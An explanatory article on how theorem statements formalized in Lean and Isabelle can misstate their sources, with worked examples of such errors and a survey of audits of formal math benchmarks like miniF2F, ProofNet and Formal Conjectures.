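# Catching wrongly formalized theorem statements by translating them back into ordinary mathematics

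## What a proof checker does not check

A proof assistant is a program for writing mathematics in a formal language and checking proofs step by step. Lean and Isabelle are two of the best known. Mathematicians use proof assistants to settle doubts about long proofs, engineers use them to verify software, and AI researchers use them to grade a model's proofs without a human reader.

A proof checker verifies the proof, but not whether the theorem was stated as intended. Someone has to translate the theorem as written in ordinary mathematical language (the *source statement*) into the proof assistant's language (the *formal statement*). If the translator leaves out a condition or picks the wrong kind of number, the program checks a proof of a different theorem and reports success. One way to catch such a mistake is to translate the formal statement back into English and compare it with the source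 statement.

A formal statement is *faithful* if it makes the same claim as its source statement. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a Google DeepMind collection of research problems written in Lean, defines a *misformalization* as a formal statement that does not faithfully capture the intended mathematics. Under this definition, a formal statement that exactly reproduces a misprinted textbook exercise can still be a misformalization, because the misprint may differ from the intended mathematics.

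### The kernel's guarantee

Lean is a proof assistant and a programming language. Its user community maintains a large mathematical library, Mathlib. Users normally write a Lean proof as a series of commands called tactics. The tactics build a proof term, which is the whole proof written in Lean's underlying logic. Lean then passes this term to the *kernel*, a small program that only checks proof terms. According to Lean's reference manual, a faulty tactic therefore does not endanger the system's soundness.

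Isabelle reaches a similar assurance by a different design. Its original author, Paulson (2022), explains in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* that a theorem in such a system is a value of a protected data type, and that only the rules of the logic can create values of that type. The system carries out the steps of a proof and then discards them, so it leaves no proof term for a second program to inspect.

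In both systems, an accepted proof shows that the formal statement follows from the definitions and axioms in use. According to the Lean manual, the system can establish that a statement has a proof, but "not whether it is the intended statement".

Stricter checking still cannot establish that a formal statement means what was intended. Lean comes with a tool called comparator for proofs that a user has reason to distrust, such as unreviewed proofs by an AI. The user writes a trusted "challenge" file containing the theorem without a proof, and the other party submits a "solution" file containing the theorem with one. Comparator confirms that the two statements and all the definitions they use match exactly, and that the proof relies only on permitted axioms. In its strictest mode, it also checks the proof with several independently written kernels. But comparator can only compare one formal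 statement with another, so human error in the challenge file remains a risk, as the Lean manual notes.

Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, call the kernel's check the "trust boundary". The source problem and its translation come before this check and the scoring of results comes after it, so people have to validate both stages by other means. No general algorithm can do this validation for them. Azerbayev, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *ProofNet*, had a human expert grade machine-made formal statements because they knew of no general automatic way to tell whether two differently written statements have the same mathematical content.

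Paulson writes that if the definitions or the theorem statements are wrong, "the proofs mean nothing". He thought this was less of a worry in mathematics, where the literature supplies the definitions, than in verifying real systems. His view of mathematics now looks a little optimistic, since auditors have found that benchmark statements are often wrong. Software has the same gap between the *specification*, the formal description of what a program must do, and what its users need.

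### Reading a formal statement

Problem 11 of the 2000 AMC 12, an American high-school contest, concerns two non-zero real numbers *a* and *b* with *ab* = *a* − *b*. It asks which of five numbers is a possible value of *a*/*b* + *b*/*a* − *ab*. The answer is 2. Zheng, Han and Polu (2021), in *MiniF2F*, print the problem in several formal languages side by side. In Lean, with a placeholder where the proof would go, it reads:

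```
theorem amc12_2000_p11 (a b : ℝ)
  (h₀ : a ≠ 0 ∧ b ≠ 0)
  (h₁ : a * b = a - b) :
  a / b + b / a - a * b = 2 := by
  sorry
```

The first line names the theorem, which has no logical effect. The *binder* `(a b : ℝ)` then introduces two variables and, after the colon, their *type*, the real numbers. The theorem is stated for all values of that type. The next two brackets are binders that introduce *hypotheses*. `h₀` labels the assumption that *a* and *b* are both non-zero (`∧` means "and"), and `h₁` labels the equation. The colon outside the brackets marks the end of the assumptions, and the *conclusion* is between that colon and `:=`.

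The proof comes after `:=`, and the word `sorry` stands in for a missing proof. Lean accepts the file with a warning and treats the gap as an extra axiom, which appears when a user lists the axioms the theorem depends on. Benchmark builders publish their statements with `sorry` at the end, and a model succeeds by replacing it with a proof that the kernel accepts. Someone checking the statement can ignore the proof, but not the definitions the statement depends on.

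Isabelle marks the same parts with words:

```
theorem amc12_2000_p11:
  fixes a b :: real
  assumes "a ≠ 0" "b ≠ 0"
    and "a * b = a - b"
  shows "a / b + b / a - a * b = 2"
  sorry
```

Here `fixes` introduces the variables and their type, `assumes` gives the hypotheses, and `shows` gives the conclusion. Isabelle also has `sorry`, and its standard build command is meant to reject any file that contains it. The December 2025 release failed to do so, and Makarius (2026) announced the fix in *Isabelle2025-2 supersedes Isabelle2025-1*.

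In English, both versions state that for all non-zero real numbers *a* and *b* with *ab* = *a* − *b*, the value of *a*/*b* + *b*/*a* − *ab* is 2. The contest problem was to find a *possible* value, which implies that such numbers exist (*a* = 1 and *b* = 1/2 will do), but the formal statement does not include that claim. It also contains the answer, because Zheng and colleagues, as a rule, built the right answer into the formal statements of multiple-choice questions. A reviewer may well accept the result as faithful, but the kernel cannot make that judgment.

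Roughly 60% of Putnam problems ask for an answer, such as a number or a set, as well as a proof. *PutnamBench* (Tsoukalas, Lee and colleagues, 2024) puts that answer in a separate definition above the theorem, so a model can be asked to supply both the answer and the proof. A reviewer therefore has to read the definition along with the theorem.

A small change to the Lean version, replacing ℝ with ℕ (the natural numbers), makes its two hypotheses contradict each other. For positive whole numbers, *ab* is at least *a*, while *a* − *b* is less than *a*, so the hypotheses can never both hold. The theorem is then true whatever its conclusion, and the kernel would accept a proof that the value is 7 as well as a proof that it is 2. A statement that is true only because its hypotheses can never all hold is called a *vacuous statement*.

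Contradictory hypotheses are not always a mistake, though. A 1987 olympiad problem asks for a proof that no function *f* from the non-negative integers to themselves satisfies *f*(*f*(*n*)) = *n* + 1987 for every *n*. In *Autoformalization with Large Language Models*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2022) had the language model Codex translate it into Isabelle. Codex's version assumes that such a function exists and has `False` as its conclusion. They rightly judged the translation perfect, since deriving `False` from that assumption proves that no such function exists.

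### Functions that always return a value

Division by zero has no value in ordinary mathematics. But a function in Lean or Isabelle/HOL, the version of Isabelle built on higher-order logic, must return a value for every input of the right type, so both systems define division by zero to return zero. In Lean, 2/0 = 0, and 2 − 3 = 0 for natural numbers. A *totalized function* is a function that is given a conventional value like these wherever ordinary mathematics leaves it undefined.

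Lean defines division by zero for convenience. Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions* mentions the alternative, which is to require a proof at each division that the denominator is not zero. That would burden every calculation. Paulson (2021) points out in *Undefined values, or what do we get when we divide by zero?* that the convention lets many laws hold without conditions, including (*a*/*b*)(*c*/*d*) = *ac*/*bd*. The law *x*/*x* = 1 still needs *x* ≠ 0. The convention creates no inconsistency, because the formal operation is a different function that agrees with ordinary division wherever ordinary division is defined.

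Lean's conventions can mislead someone reading a statement. In a December 2025 discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive (2025), a Lean user complained that they had taken formulas for integrals to imply that the integrals exist. Jireh Loreaux replied that the conventions are worth the possible misreading and do not lead to invalid proofs. Both were right, but the complaint matters more to someone checking a statement.

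Deleting the hypothesis `h₀` from the contest problem shows why. On paper this would do no harm, since anyone who writes *a*/*b* takes *b* to be non-zero. In Lean, *a* = *b* = 0 would then satisfy the remaining hypothesis and make the left side of the conclusion 0. The theorem would therefore imply that 0 = 2, so no one could prove it.

The convention that applies depends on the types involved. According to *Natural numbers*, an older page of Lean's documentation, the same expression 5 − 10 equals 0 for natural numbers and −5 for integers. Lean's natural numbers also start at 0, so a translator who wants a positive integer has to add a hypothesis that excludes 0. Some operations have no obvious default. In the approach Paulson describes, the limit of a sequence that does not converge is still a number, but nobody can know which.

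### The benchmarks

Much of the evidence about misformalization comes from benchmarks, collections of formal statements on which researchers test theorem-proving models.

- **miniF2F** has 488 statements from high-school competitions, the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and school and undergraduate courses. Zheng and colleagues and their contributors wrote them by hand in Lean 3 and Metamath, another proof language, with partial versions in Isabelle and HOL Light.
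- **ProofNet** has 371 statements, mostly undergraduate textbook exercises, which annotators proficient in Lean wrote in Lean 3, a version that its developers no longer maintain.
- **PutnamBench** began with 640 problems from the Putnam, a North American undergraduate competition. Two doctoral students and five undergraduates formalized all of them by hand in Lean 4 and Isabelle, and 412 in Coq (now Rocq). By the time of *Ax-Prover* (2025), the Lean part had grown to 660.
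- **CombiBench** has 100 combinatorics problems in Lean 4, chiefly from a standard textbook and the IMO. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *CombiBench*, credit the formal statements to five doctoral students and a master's student.
- **FormalMATH** has 5,560 problems and **ProverBench** 325, all in Lean 4, by the count of Ammanamanchi and colleagues.
- **Formal Conjectures** has 7,559 statements in Lean 4, of which 1,642 are open research problems. They come from sources such as Paul Erdős's problems and the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. Contributors wrote the early ones by hand and now mostly use AI tools, and human reviewers check every contribution.

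The time needed to formalize a statement varies widely. Zheng and colleagues report about 15 minutes to write one and half that to review it. For Putnam problems, Tsoukalas and colleagues report 25 minutes, plus about 10 for a second person to check the result. Almost every IMO-level problem in CombiBench took more than three hours, and some took more than eight. Mathlib has little combinatorics, so the team often had to define the objects in a problem before stating it. The longest statement runs to 67 lines. Comparing 67 lines of code with a paragraph of English is much harder than reading the contest problem above.

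Some of these statements are now used to check important results. In 2026, a counterexample was announced to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known conjecture about polynomial maps, and a formal proof then confirmed the counterexample against the statement already in *Formal Conjectures*. Anyone who relies on that confirmation also relies on the people who wrote and reviewed the statement to have formalized the conjecture correctly.

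### Translating a statement back

*Autoformalization* is machine translation from ordinary mathematical language into a formal language. *Informalization* is translation from a formal language into ordinary language, and the word also refers to the resulting text. A *blind informalization* is written by a person or model that has not seen the source statement. This guards against the writer stating the theorem they know was intended instead of what the code means.

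A *round trip* translates a formal statement back into ordinary mathematics and compares the result with the source statement. The main alternative is a *direct judge*, a model that takes the source statement and the formal statement together and outputs whether they agree. One useful figure for comparing such methods is *defect recall*, the share of unfaithful statements that a check flags.

A round trip is more likely to catch one of the two changes to the contest problem than the other. If ℕ replaces ℝ, an accurate blind informalization opens with "for all natural numbers", and the mismatch with "real numbers" is hard to overlook. If `h₀` is deleted, the English lacks only the phrase "non-zero", which a mathematician might supply without noticing. A search for counterexamples, however, would find *a* = *b* = 0 at once.

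A reviewer first learns which errors to expect, then translates the formal statement back into ordinary mathematics without looking at the source, or has a model do so, and compares the result with the source clause by clause. The reviewer then runs checks that do not depend on reading, such as searching for counterexamples, before deciding whether to accept, repair or reject the formal statement.

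## The kinds of error to look for in a formal statement

A formal statement can be wrong because the translator made a mistake. It can also be a correct translation of a source that leaves something out or contains an error of its own. *Formal Conjectures* sorts misformalizations along these lines into six categories, and counts 291 corrected cases from its own collection:

| Origin | Category | What went wrong | Cases |
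|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Syntactic | Lean parses the code differently from what the formalizer expected | 9 (3%) |
| Translation | Semantic | A type or operation in Lean behaves differently from its counterpart on paper | 103 (35%) |
| Translation | Misrepresentation | The code has a wrong quantifier or connective, or lacks a hypothesis that the source contains | 140 (48%) |
| Underspecified source | Implicit convention | The source relies on a condition that specialists take for granted | 23 (8%) |
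| Source | Reporting | The problem changed as later authors repeated it | 15 (5%) |
| Source | Mathematical | The source contains a mathematical error or does not express what its author meant | 1 (0.3%) |

These are only the errors that someone noticed. People tend to notice a mistake that makes an open problem trivial, because a prover soon settles the problem. A statement slightly weaker than intended can go unnoticed for much longer. The collection also consists largely of research problems, so textbook exercises may have a different mix of errors.

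*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) divides the errors into finer logical categories, such as a wrong negation or a reversed implication, and bases several of them on an earlier analysis of 604,000 erroneous translations by students. *FormalRx* (2026) cautions that experts often disagree about what counts as a mismatch and that annotators do not share definitions of the error types. The percentages above are therefore rough.

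### Missing brackets

Erdős Problem 1054 concerns the running totals that result from adding up a number's divisors, starting with the smallest. It defines *f*(*n*) as the least whole number that has *n* among its running totals. The question is whether the limit superior of *f*(*n*)/*n* is infinite, which means that the ratio takes arbitrarily large values. *Formal Conjectures* prints the faulty line and its repair:

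```
-- before
atTop.limsup (fun n ↦ (f n : EReal) / n = ⊤) ↔ answer(sorry)
-- after
atTop.limsup (fun n ↦ (f n : EReal) / n) = ⊤ ↔ answer(sorry)
```

`EReal` is the type of real numbers together with plus and minus infinity, and `⊤` is infinity. `answer(sorry)` is a placeholder that the solver replaces with `True` or `False` before proving the equivalence.

In the faulty line, the bracket closes too late, so "equals infinity" becomes part of the function. Lean then takes the limit superior of a sequence of propositions instead of a sequence of ratios. Lean accepts this because it orders propositions, with false below true. In English, the question becomes whether *f*(*n*)/*n* equals infinity for infinitely many *n*. A ratio of two positive whole numbers is never infinite, so the answer is trivially no.

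Operator precedence causes similar errors in Isabelle. Wu and colleagues had Codex translate an exercise on finding the value of |−3² + 4|, which is 5. Codex wrote `- 3 ^2 + 4`, but the expression needs brackets around `3 ^2` to have the intended meaning in Isabelle.

### Types and operations that behave unexpectedly

A semantic error often looks right to a mathematician, because the code closely resembles what they would write on paper. One definition in the Google DeepMind collection was meant to pick out the polynomials whose coefficients are all odd:

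```
-- before
∀ i : ℕ, Odd (f.coeff i)
-- after
∀ i ≤ f.natDegree, Odd (f.coeff i)
```

The first version means that the coefficient of *x*ⁱ is odd for every natural number *i*. In Lean, a polynomial has a coefficient for every power of *x*, and all those above its degree are 0, which is even. No polynomial satisfies the definition, so any theorem that assumes a polynomial does is vacuous. The corrected version covers only the coefficients up to the degree. An earlier version of *Formal Conjectures* gave a different correction, which required only the non-zero coefficients to be odd. The polynomial *x*² + 1 would satisfy that definition, even though its coefficient of *x* is 0.

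Zero causes many of these errors, because Lean counts it as a natural number. A group has polynomial growth if, for some constants *C* and *d*, products of at most *n* generators reach at most *C*·*n*ᵈ elements. The collection's definition originally imposed this bound for every natural number *n*:

```
-- before
∀ n : ℕ, (GrowthFunction S n : ℝ) ≤ C * (n : ℝ) ^ d
-- after
∀ n > 0, (GrowthFunction S n : ℝ) ≤ C * (n : ℝ) ^ d
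```

At *n* = 0 the only element counted is the identity, so the left side is 1. The right side is 0 unless *d* is 0. The old definition therefore forces *d* = 0, which gives a constant bound that only finite groups satisfy. This excludes the integers under addition, whose growth is linear.

*Formal Conjectures* also lists truncated subtraction as a typical semantic error. An Isabelle statement from miniF2F shows how much harm it can do. The source problem concerns a two-digit number *m* for which the inverse of 6 modulo *m* exists and is congruent to 6². It asks for *m*, and the answer is 43. Wu and colleagues reproduce the formal version, shown here without its labels:

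```
fixes m x :: nat
assumes "10 ≤ m"
  and "m ≤ 99"
  and "(6 * x) mod m = 1"
  and "(x - 6^2) mod m = 0"
shows "m = 43"
```

The last assumption was supposed to mean that *x* and 36 leave the same remainder on division by *m*. But *x* is a natural number, so Isabelle evaluates *x* − 36 as 0 whenever *x* is at most 36, and the assumption then holds for any *m*. The values *m* = 11 and *x* = 2 satisfy every assumption, since 12 leaves remainder 1 on division by 11. The theorem is false, but declaring both variables as integers would repair it.

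Isabelle can also infer a type the translator did not intend. In another of Codex's exercises, the problem is to find the sum of ⌊log₂ *N*⌋ as *N* runs from 1 to 1024, which is 8204. Codex did not specify a type for *N* inside the sum. As Wu and colleagues explain, Isabelle infers that *N* is a real number, so the range becomes an interval with infinitely many members. Isabelle assigns the value 0 to a sum over an infinite set, so the theorem becomes 0 = 8204. Explicitly converting *N* from an integer to a real number inside the logarithm fixes the error.

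The hardest semantic errors to see involve a library definition with a familiar name. Erdős Problem 274 asks whether a group can have an exact covering by more than one coset, all of different sizes. (A coset is a shifted copy of a subgroup, and in an exact covering every element of the group lies in exactly one of the cosets.) The faulty version used Mathlib's `Partition`:

```
∃ (P : Partition (⊤ : Subgroup G)), 1 < P.parts.ncard ∧ ...
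```

`Partition` requires the union of the parts to be the whole set when applied to sets, but only requires the parts to *generate* the whole group when applied to subgroups. For example, two subgroups of order 2 can generate a group of four elements even though their union contains only three of them. The repair adds a definition stating that the cosets are disjoint and that their union is the group. A further correction changes the question from one about a given group to whether any such group exists.

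### Wrong quantifiers and connectives

The largest category is misrepresentation, where the code departs from the source's own words, regardless of the proof assistant's conventions. Erdős Problem 944 is the question of whether, for every *k* ≥ 4 and *r* ≥ 1, there is a graph that, among other things, needs *k* colours for neighbouring vertices to have different colours.

```
-- before
∀ k ≥ 4, ∀ r ≥ 1, ∃ (G : SimpleGraph V), G.IsErdos944 k r
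-- after
∀ k ≥ 4, ∀ r ≥ 1, ∃ (V : Type u) (G : SimpleGraph V), G.IsErdos944 k r
```

The old version declares the vertex set `V` earlier in the file, not in this line, so Lean treats it as given before the theorem begins. In English, the question is then whether a *given* set of vertices has a suitable graph for every *k* and *r*. A set with one vertex does not, since its only graph needs one colour. The repair lets the vertex set depend on *k* and *r*.

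A superfluous quantifier can be just as damaging. One miniF2F problem asks for the inverse of 24 modulo 11², which is 116. The Isabelle version that Wu and colleagues reproduce is:

```
fixes b :: int
assumes "∀b::int. 0 ≤ b ∧ b ≤ 11^2 ∧ [b * 24 = 1] (mod (11^2))"
shows "b = 116"
```

The source describes one number *b*, but the assumption means that *every* integer lies between 0 and 121 and is an inverse of 24. That is false, so the statement is vacuous. Deleting `∀b::int.` fixes the statement.

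The connectives "and", "or", "if" and "if and only if" offer similar opportunities for error. *StepFun-Formalizer* (2025) gives the example of an "if and only if" formalized in one direction only. In another case from Wu and colleagues, the source asks for the largest *t* that satisfies

(13*t*² − 34*t* + 12)/(3*t* − 2) + 5*t* = 6*t* − 1.

The answer is 5/2. Codex split this equation into two assumptions, 13*t*² − 34*t* + 12 = 3*t* − 2 and 5*t* = 6*t* − 1. The second gives *t* = 1, which turns the first into −9 = 1, so the result is again vacuous.

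Sometimes a translator chooses the wrong relation because its name sounds like the right one. Dai, Yan and Lin (2026), in *The Signal-Coverage Matrix*, found such an error in ProofNet#, a Lean benchmark of 186 undergraduate textbook problems. The exercise, from Dummit and Foote's algebra textbook, is to prove that a polynomial *p* is a zero divisor exactly when some non-zero constant *b* satisfies *bp* = 0. A zero divisor is an element whose product with some non-zero element is 0. The reference statement instead uses *p* ∣ 0, or "*p* divides 0", which is true of every polynomial. It therefore implies that such a constant exists for every polynomial, which is false for *p* = 1.

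### Missing hypotheses and missing parts of the question

Brouwer's fixed-point theorem concerns a continuous function from a compact convex set *S* to itself. It states that some point *x* of *S* satisfies *f*(*x*) = *x*. Codex's Isabelle version has these assumptions and conclusion:

```
assumes "continuous_on S f"
  "compact S"
  "convex S"
shows "∃x∈S. f x = x"
```

Translated back into English, Codex's formal statement is that every continuous function *f* on a compact convex set *S* has a fixed point. This is false for *f*(*x*) = *x* + 1 on the interval from 0 to 1, because *x* + 1 never equals *x*. Codex left out "to itself", and Wu and colleagues note that the statement needs the assumption that *f* maps *S* into *S*. The theorem in Isabelle's own library has that assumption and also requires *S* to be non-empty, which the English source did not mention.

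A theorem can remain true after a hypothesis is dropped. In another exercise, the product of two three-digit palindromes is 436,995, and the task is to find their sum, which is 1,332. Codex omitted only the word "palindromes". The theorem is still true, because 585 × 747 is the only way to write 436,995 as a product of two three-digit numbers. The formal statement is stronger than the source, and a proof of it would also solve the original exercise.

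Adding a hypothesis weakens a theorem, because it then covers fewer cases. In *Formalizing Numerical Analysis*, Meek, Ge and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to formalize John Butcher's textbook on numerical methods for differential equations, and then audited the results. One formal theorem requires a bound on the norm of a matrix, but the book's version does not. The book states another theorem for doubly companion matrices of any size *n* × *n*, but the agents proved only seven separate theorems, for *n* = 1 to *n* = 7. Lean accepted all seven, though none of them covers matrices larger than 7 × 7.

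Omitting part of a multi-part statement was the most common mismatch in a sample that two of the researchers checked by hand. For example, one definition in the book introduces three related quantities, but the agents formalized only one.

Formalizations of competition problems often omit a word that is essential to the problem. One exercise is to find the *smallest* four-digit number divisible by 47, which is 1034. Codex's version assumes that a natural number *x* has four digits and is a multiple of 47, and its conclusion is `x = 1034`. This means that every four-digit multiple of 47 equals 1034, which is false because 1081 is also one. A corrected statement must add the condition that no smaller four-digit number is divisible by 47.

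Human formalizers make similar omissions. In one miniF2F problem, the task is to find the minimum value of *y* = *x*² − 6*x* + 13, which is 4. The Isabelle version concludes only that 4 ≤ *y*, not that *y* ever equals 4, so it would still be provable with 3 in place of 4. In another, the task is to find *f*(*f*(*f*(*f*(4)))) for a function *f* defined by cases. The answer is 1, but the Isabelle version states only that *f*(4) = −1, which is the first of the four steps.

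### Sources that are incomplete or wrong

For 39 of the 291 corrected cases, or 13%, *Formal Conjectures* traces the trouble to the source. Most of these involve an implicit convention.

Problem 58 on the mathematician Ben Green's list of open problems concerns two sets *A* and *B* of whole numbers from 1 to *N*, each with at least *N*^0.49 members. The question is whether the sum of some member of *A* and some member of *B* must be composite, meaning a product of two smaller positive whole numbers.

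```
-- before
∀ᵉ (N ≥ (1 : ℕ)) (A ⊆ Finset.Icc 1 N) (B ⊆ Finset.Icc 1 N), ...
-- after
∀ᶠ (N : ℕ) in Filter.atTop, ∀ᵉ (A ⊆ Finset.Icc 1 N) (B ⊆ Finset.Icc 1 N), ...
```

The old version begins "for all *N* ≥ 1". At *N* = 1 both sets can be {1}, and the only sum is 2, which is prime. Number theorists would understand the question to be about large *N*, and the repaired version begins "for all sufficiently large *N*".

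Erdős Problem 128 shows how the categories overlap. The question is whether a graph on *n* vertices must contain a triangle if every *induced* subgraph on at least half the vertices has more than *n*²/50 edges. An induced subgraph keeps all the edges between its vertices. The website the formalizers worked from said only "subgraph". An ordinary subgraph can have no edges, so no graph satisfies that version of the condition, and the problem becomes trivial. *Formal Conjectures* classifies this under implicit conventions, but notes that it could also count as a reporting error, because Erdős wrote "induced subgraph". The formal statement also had a wrongly quantified variable and a wrong inequality. The paper cites four separate sets of changes to this problem.

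A clearer reporting error occurred in an internal draft of Erdős Problem 918, which is about infinite graphs. The chromatic number of a graph is the smallest number of colours that gives neighbouring vertices different colours, and ℵ₀, ℵ₁ and ℵ₂ are the three smallest infinite sizes. The problem asks for a graph with ℵ₂ vertices and chromatic number ℵ₂ in which every subgraph on ℵ₁ vertices has chromatic number *at most* ℵ₀. Erdős and András Hajnal put it that way in 1968, but a 1969 paper by Erdős lacked the "at most". The draft followed the later wording:

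```
-- before
(G.induce W).chromaticCardinal = ℵ_0
-- after
(G.induce W).chromaticCardinal ≤ ℵ_0
```

In English, the draft requires these subgraphs to have chromatic number *exactly* ℵ₀. The formalizers learned of the ambiguity after commenters on the website found a trivial solution for ordinary subgraphs and Google DeepMind's prover AlphaProof found one for induced subgraphs.

The only mathematical error in the count is Erdős Problem 728. The website's version asks whether, for all positive ε and *C*, there are whole numbers *a*, *b* and *n* such that *a* and *b* both exceed ε*n*, *a*! *b*! divides *n*! (*a* + *b* − *n*)!, and *a* + *b* > *n* + *C* log *n*. The formal statement matched this faithfully:

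```
-- before
∀ (ε C : ℝ) (hε : 0 < ε) (hC : 0 < C), ∃ a b n : ℕ,
  ... ∧ a + b > n + C * log n
-- after
∀ᶠ ε : ℝ in 𝓝[>] 0, ∀ C > (0 : ℝ), ∀ C' > C, ∃ a b n : ℕ,
  ... ∧ a + b > n + C * log n ∧ a + b < n + C' * log n
```

If ε is less than 1, there is an easy solution. Setting *a* = *n* makes the two products of factorials equal, and any sufficiently large *b* satisfies the remaining conditions. The intended problem requires a small ε and an upper bound on *a* + *b*, which rules out a very large *b*. The repair adds both conditions.

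### The Isabelle record

Much less documentation exists for Isabelle. A maintained fork of the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues offers "many formal statement fixes", and its second version dates from October 2022. Its description does not list the individual fixes or separate the Isabelle fixes from those in other languages. There also seems to be no published breakdown of corrections to the Isabelle half of PutnamBench.

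Most of the detailed evidence comes from Wu and colleagues, who inspected Codex's translations of 150 competition problems. They judged 38 perfect and gave the other 112 a total of 177 error labels, because one translation can fail in several ways. The most common error, with 46 cases, is failing to match a concept such as "greatest" with Isabelle's definition of it. Another 35 cases involve functions applied wrongly, and 26 involve missing or inconsistent assumptions. These figures are for a model from 2022, and models have improved greatly since then.

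The same paper also contains evidence of errors by human formalizers, which it does not comment on. Its prompts gave Codex 20 human-written Isabelle statements from miniF2F as example translations, and at least six do not match their sources. Four appear above: the two about modular inverses, the minimum that is only a bound, and the function applied once instead of four times. A fifth asks for a sum of products of inverses modulo a prime *p*. The sum is congruent to 2 modulo *p*, but the formal statement concludes that it equals 2. For *p* = 7, with inverses between 1 and 6, the sum is 58.

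The sixth is a subtraction of complex numbers, (9 − 4*i*) − (−3 − 4*i*) = 12. The formalizer wrote the imaginary part of each number as `Im (-4)`, which is 0 because −4 is real. The theorem therefore states that 9 − (−3) = 12. This is true, and the answer matches the source, but the problem no longer involves imaginary numbers.

Even the translations that the researchers called perfect include a mistake. In one exercise, Annie and Barbara meet at the midpoint between their homes and walk up to Charlie's, a distance of 5 units. Codex wrote that Annie's and Barbara's distances from Charlie add up to 5, but with the coordinates given, they add up to about 34. A reviewer can easily accept the statement without working out what it means, because it has the right names, points and answer.

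### Easier, unprovable or merely different

The same kind of error can have different effects. Dropping a hypothesis made Codex's version of Brouwer's theorem false but left the palindrome exercise true. Someone using the theorem needs to know whether the formal statement is easier to prove than the source, impossible to prove, or just a different problem.

A formal statement that is easier than the original is the most dangerous kind of error in a benchmark, because a model gets credit for a theorem it has not proved. Dai and colleagues found an example in ProofNet#. The exercise is to prove that 1/2 + 1/3 + ⋯ + 1/*n* is never an integer. In the reference statement, every term of the sum is 1/(*n* + 2), so the total is *n*/(*n* + 2). For positive *n* this lies strictly between 0 and 1, so the proof takes one line. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) classified most of miniF2F's problems as simpler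 than intended.

An unprovable statement lowers a model's score and can waste a lot of computing time. It is easier to detect, because one counterexample is enough to show that it is false. For an open question, though, a false formal statement can also be easy to disprove. A solver can answer "no" to the faulty version of Green's problem by pointing to *N* = 1, and might then claim to have settled an open problem.

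Other errors produce a valid problem that is not the intended one. In one exercise that Codex formalized, Jack's and Jill's walking speeds are given as two expressions in *x*, and the goal is to find their common speed, which is 4 miles per hour. Codex omitted a denominator from Jill's expression and made *x* the answer instead of the speed. The wrong equation happens to have the solution *x* = 4 (in the real problem, *x* is 13), so the formal theorem is true and its answer matches the answer key.

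Some differences are harmless. One miniF2F problem asks for the value of *a* in an equation that contains √(1 + *a*). The Isabelle version assumes that 1 + *a* > 0, but the Lean 3 version does not. Lean defines the square root of a negative number as 0, so for *a* below −1 the left side of the equation is 3 instead of the required 6. Omitting the assumption therefore adds no solutions, and both versions are acceptable.

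*Formal Conjectures* reports how often each effect occurred in a fixed sample. The team audited 100 statements from the collection's first frozen release, using later repairs together with manual and AI-assisted checks. They found 14 to be unfaithful:

- 7 had minor changes of meaning that left a valid problem at least as hard as the original.
- 4 were unprovable as stated, so no system can score above 96%.
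- 3 were weaker than intended, and at most 2 of those had a trivial shortcut.

The team concludes that the errors barely affect its published scores, which seems right because only three statements could give a model undeserved credit. But errors remain in a frozen release, and the team describes 14% as a lower bound on the error rate. That figure does not cover open problems, because the sample contained none. Half of the sample was solved research problems, and most of the rest was tests and supporting lemmas, which are usually simpler to state.

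### Which errors show up in English

A literal English reading gives each part of the code the meaning it has in the proof assistant, including conventions such as 2 − 3 = 0. The table shows whether comparing this reading with the source would expose each kind of error. A misrepresentation usually shows up as a difference in wording. A semantic error shows up only if the writer explains what the types and definitions do. If the error is in the source, the English can match it exactly, so the comparison may not reveal the error.

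| Kind of error | Example | Would a literal English reading show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Syntactic | Brackets in Erdős 1054 | Yes, if the writer follows Lean's parsing and not the apparent intention |
| Semantic: conventional values | *x* − 36 in the problem about the inverse of 6 | Only if the English explains that the difference is 0 when *x* is below 36 |
| Semantic: zero | Polynomial growth | Only if the English mentions that *n* can be 0 and the reader tries that value |
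| Semantic: library definitions | `Partition` in Erdős 274 | Only if the writer explains the definition instead of repeating its name |
| Misrepresentation: quantifier or connective | The inverse of 24; Erdős 944 | Usually, though for Erdős 944 the writer must also read the earlier declaration of `V` |
| Misrepresentation: hypothesis dropped or added | Brouwer's theorem | Yes, but a missing phrase is easy to overlook without a clause-by-clause comparison |
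| Misrepresentation: part of the question dropped | The smallest multiple of 47 | Yes, with the same caution |
| Implicit convention | Green's Problem 58 | Rarely, since the English can match the source; a specialist might question "for all *N* ≥ 1" |
| Reporting | Erdős 918 | Not by comparison with the altered version, but yes by comparison with the 1968 paper |
| Mathematical | Erdős 728 | No, because the English reproduces the faulty source |

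## How many benchmark statements were wrong

Audits of the same benchmark have produced very different error rates. For miniF2F, *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* reports errors in about 40% of the formal statements, while *ReForm* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports them in 16.4%. For ProofNet, *ReForm* reports 38.5% and *Ground False* reports 56%. For *FYAN*, Zhao, Zou and colleagues (2026) re-read 300 of the statements that Chen's team had labelled and rejected 56 that had passed. Google DeepMind's audit of its own collection found errors in 14% of statements. Much of the spread comes from differences in what each team counted as an error.

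| Audit | Statements | What counted as an error | Share with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* | 488 from miniF2F | Any departure from the original competition problem, including changes that only make the proof easier | About 40% |
| Chen and colleagues | 488 from miniF2F | Any difference in meaning from the benchmark's English, including an answer that the English does not give | 16.4% |
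| Chen and colleagues | 371 from ProofNet | The same | 38.5% |
| *Ground False* | 367 from ProofNet | The formal statement is false, or is not false but unfaithful | 56% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 150 that Chen's team had passed | Any difference that a reader cannot see through at a glance | 37% |

### Two standards for miniF2F

*miniF2F-Lean Revisited* found that the English and Lean statements did not match in more than half of the benchmark's 488 problems. The researchers checked every problem by hand, using the official competition papers where these existed, and changed over 300 Lean statements. They wanted the benchmark to be a fair olympiad for AI systems, in which a system reads each problem in English, translates it into Lean and proves the result. The system gets credit only if the theorem it proved is the original problem.

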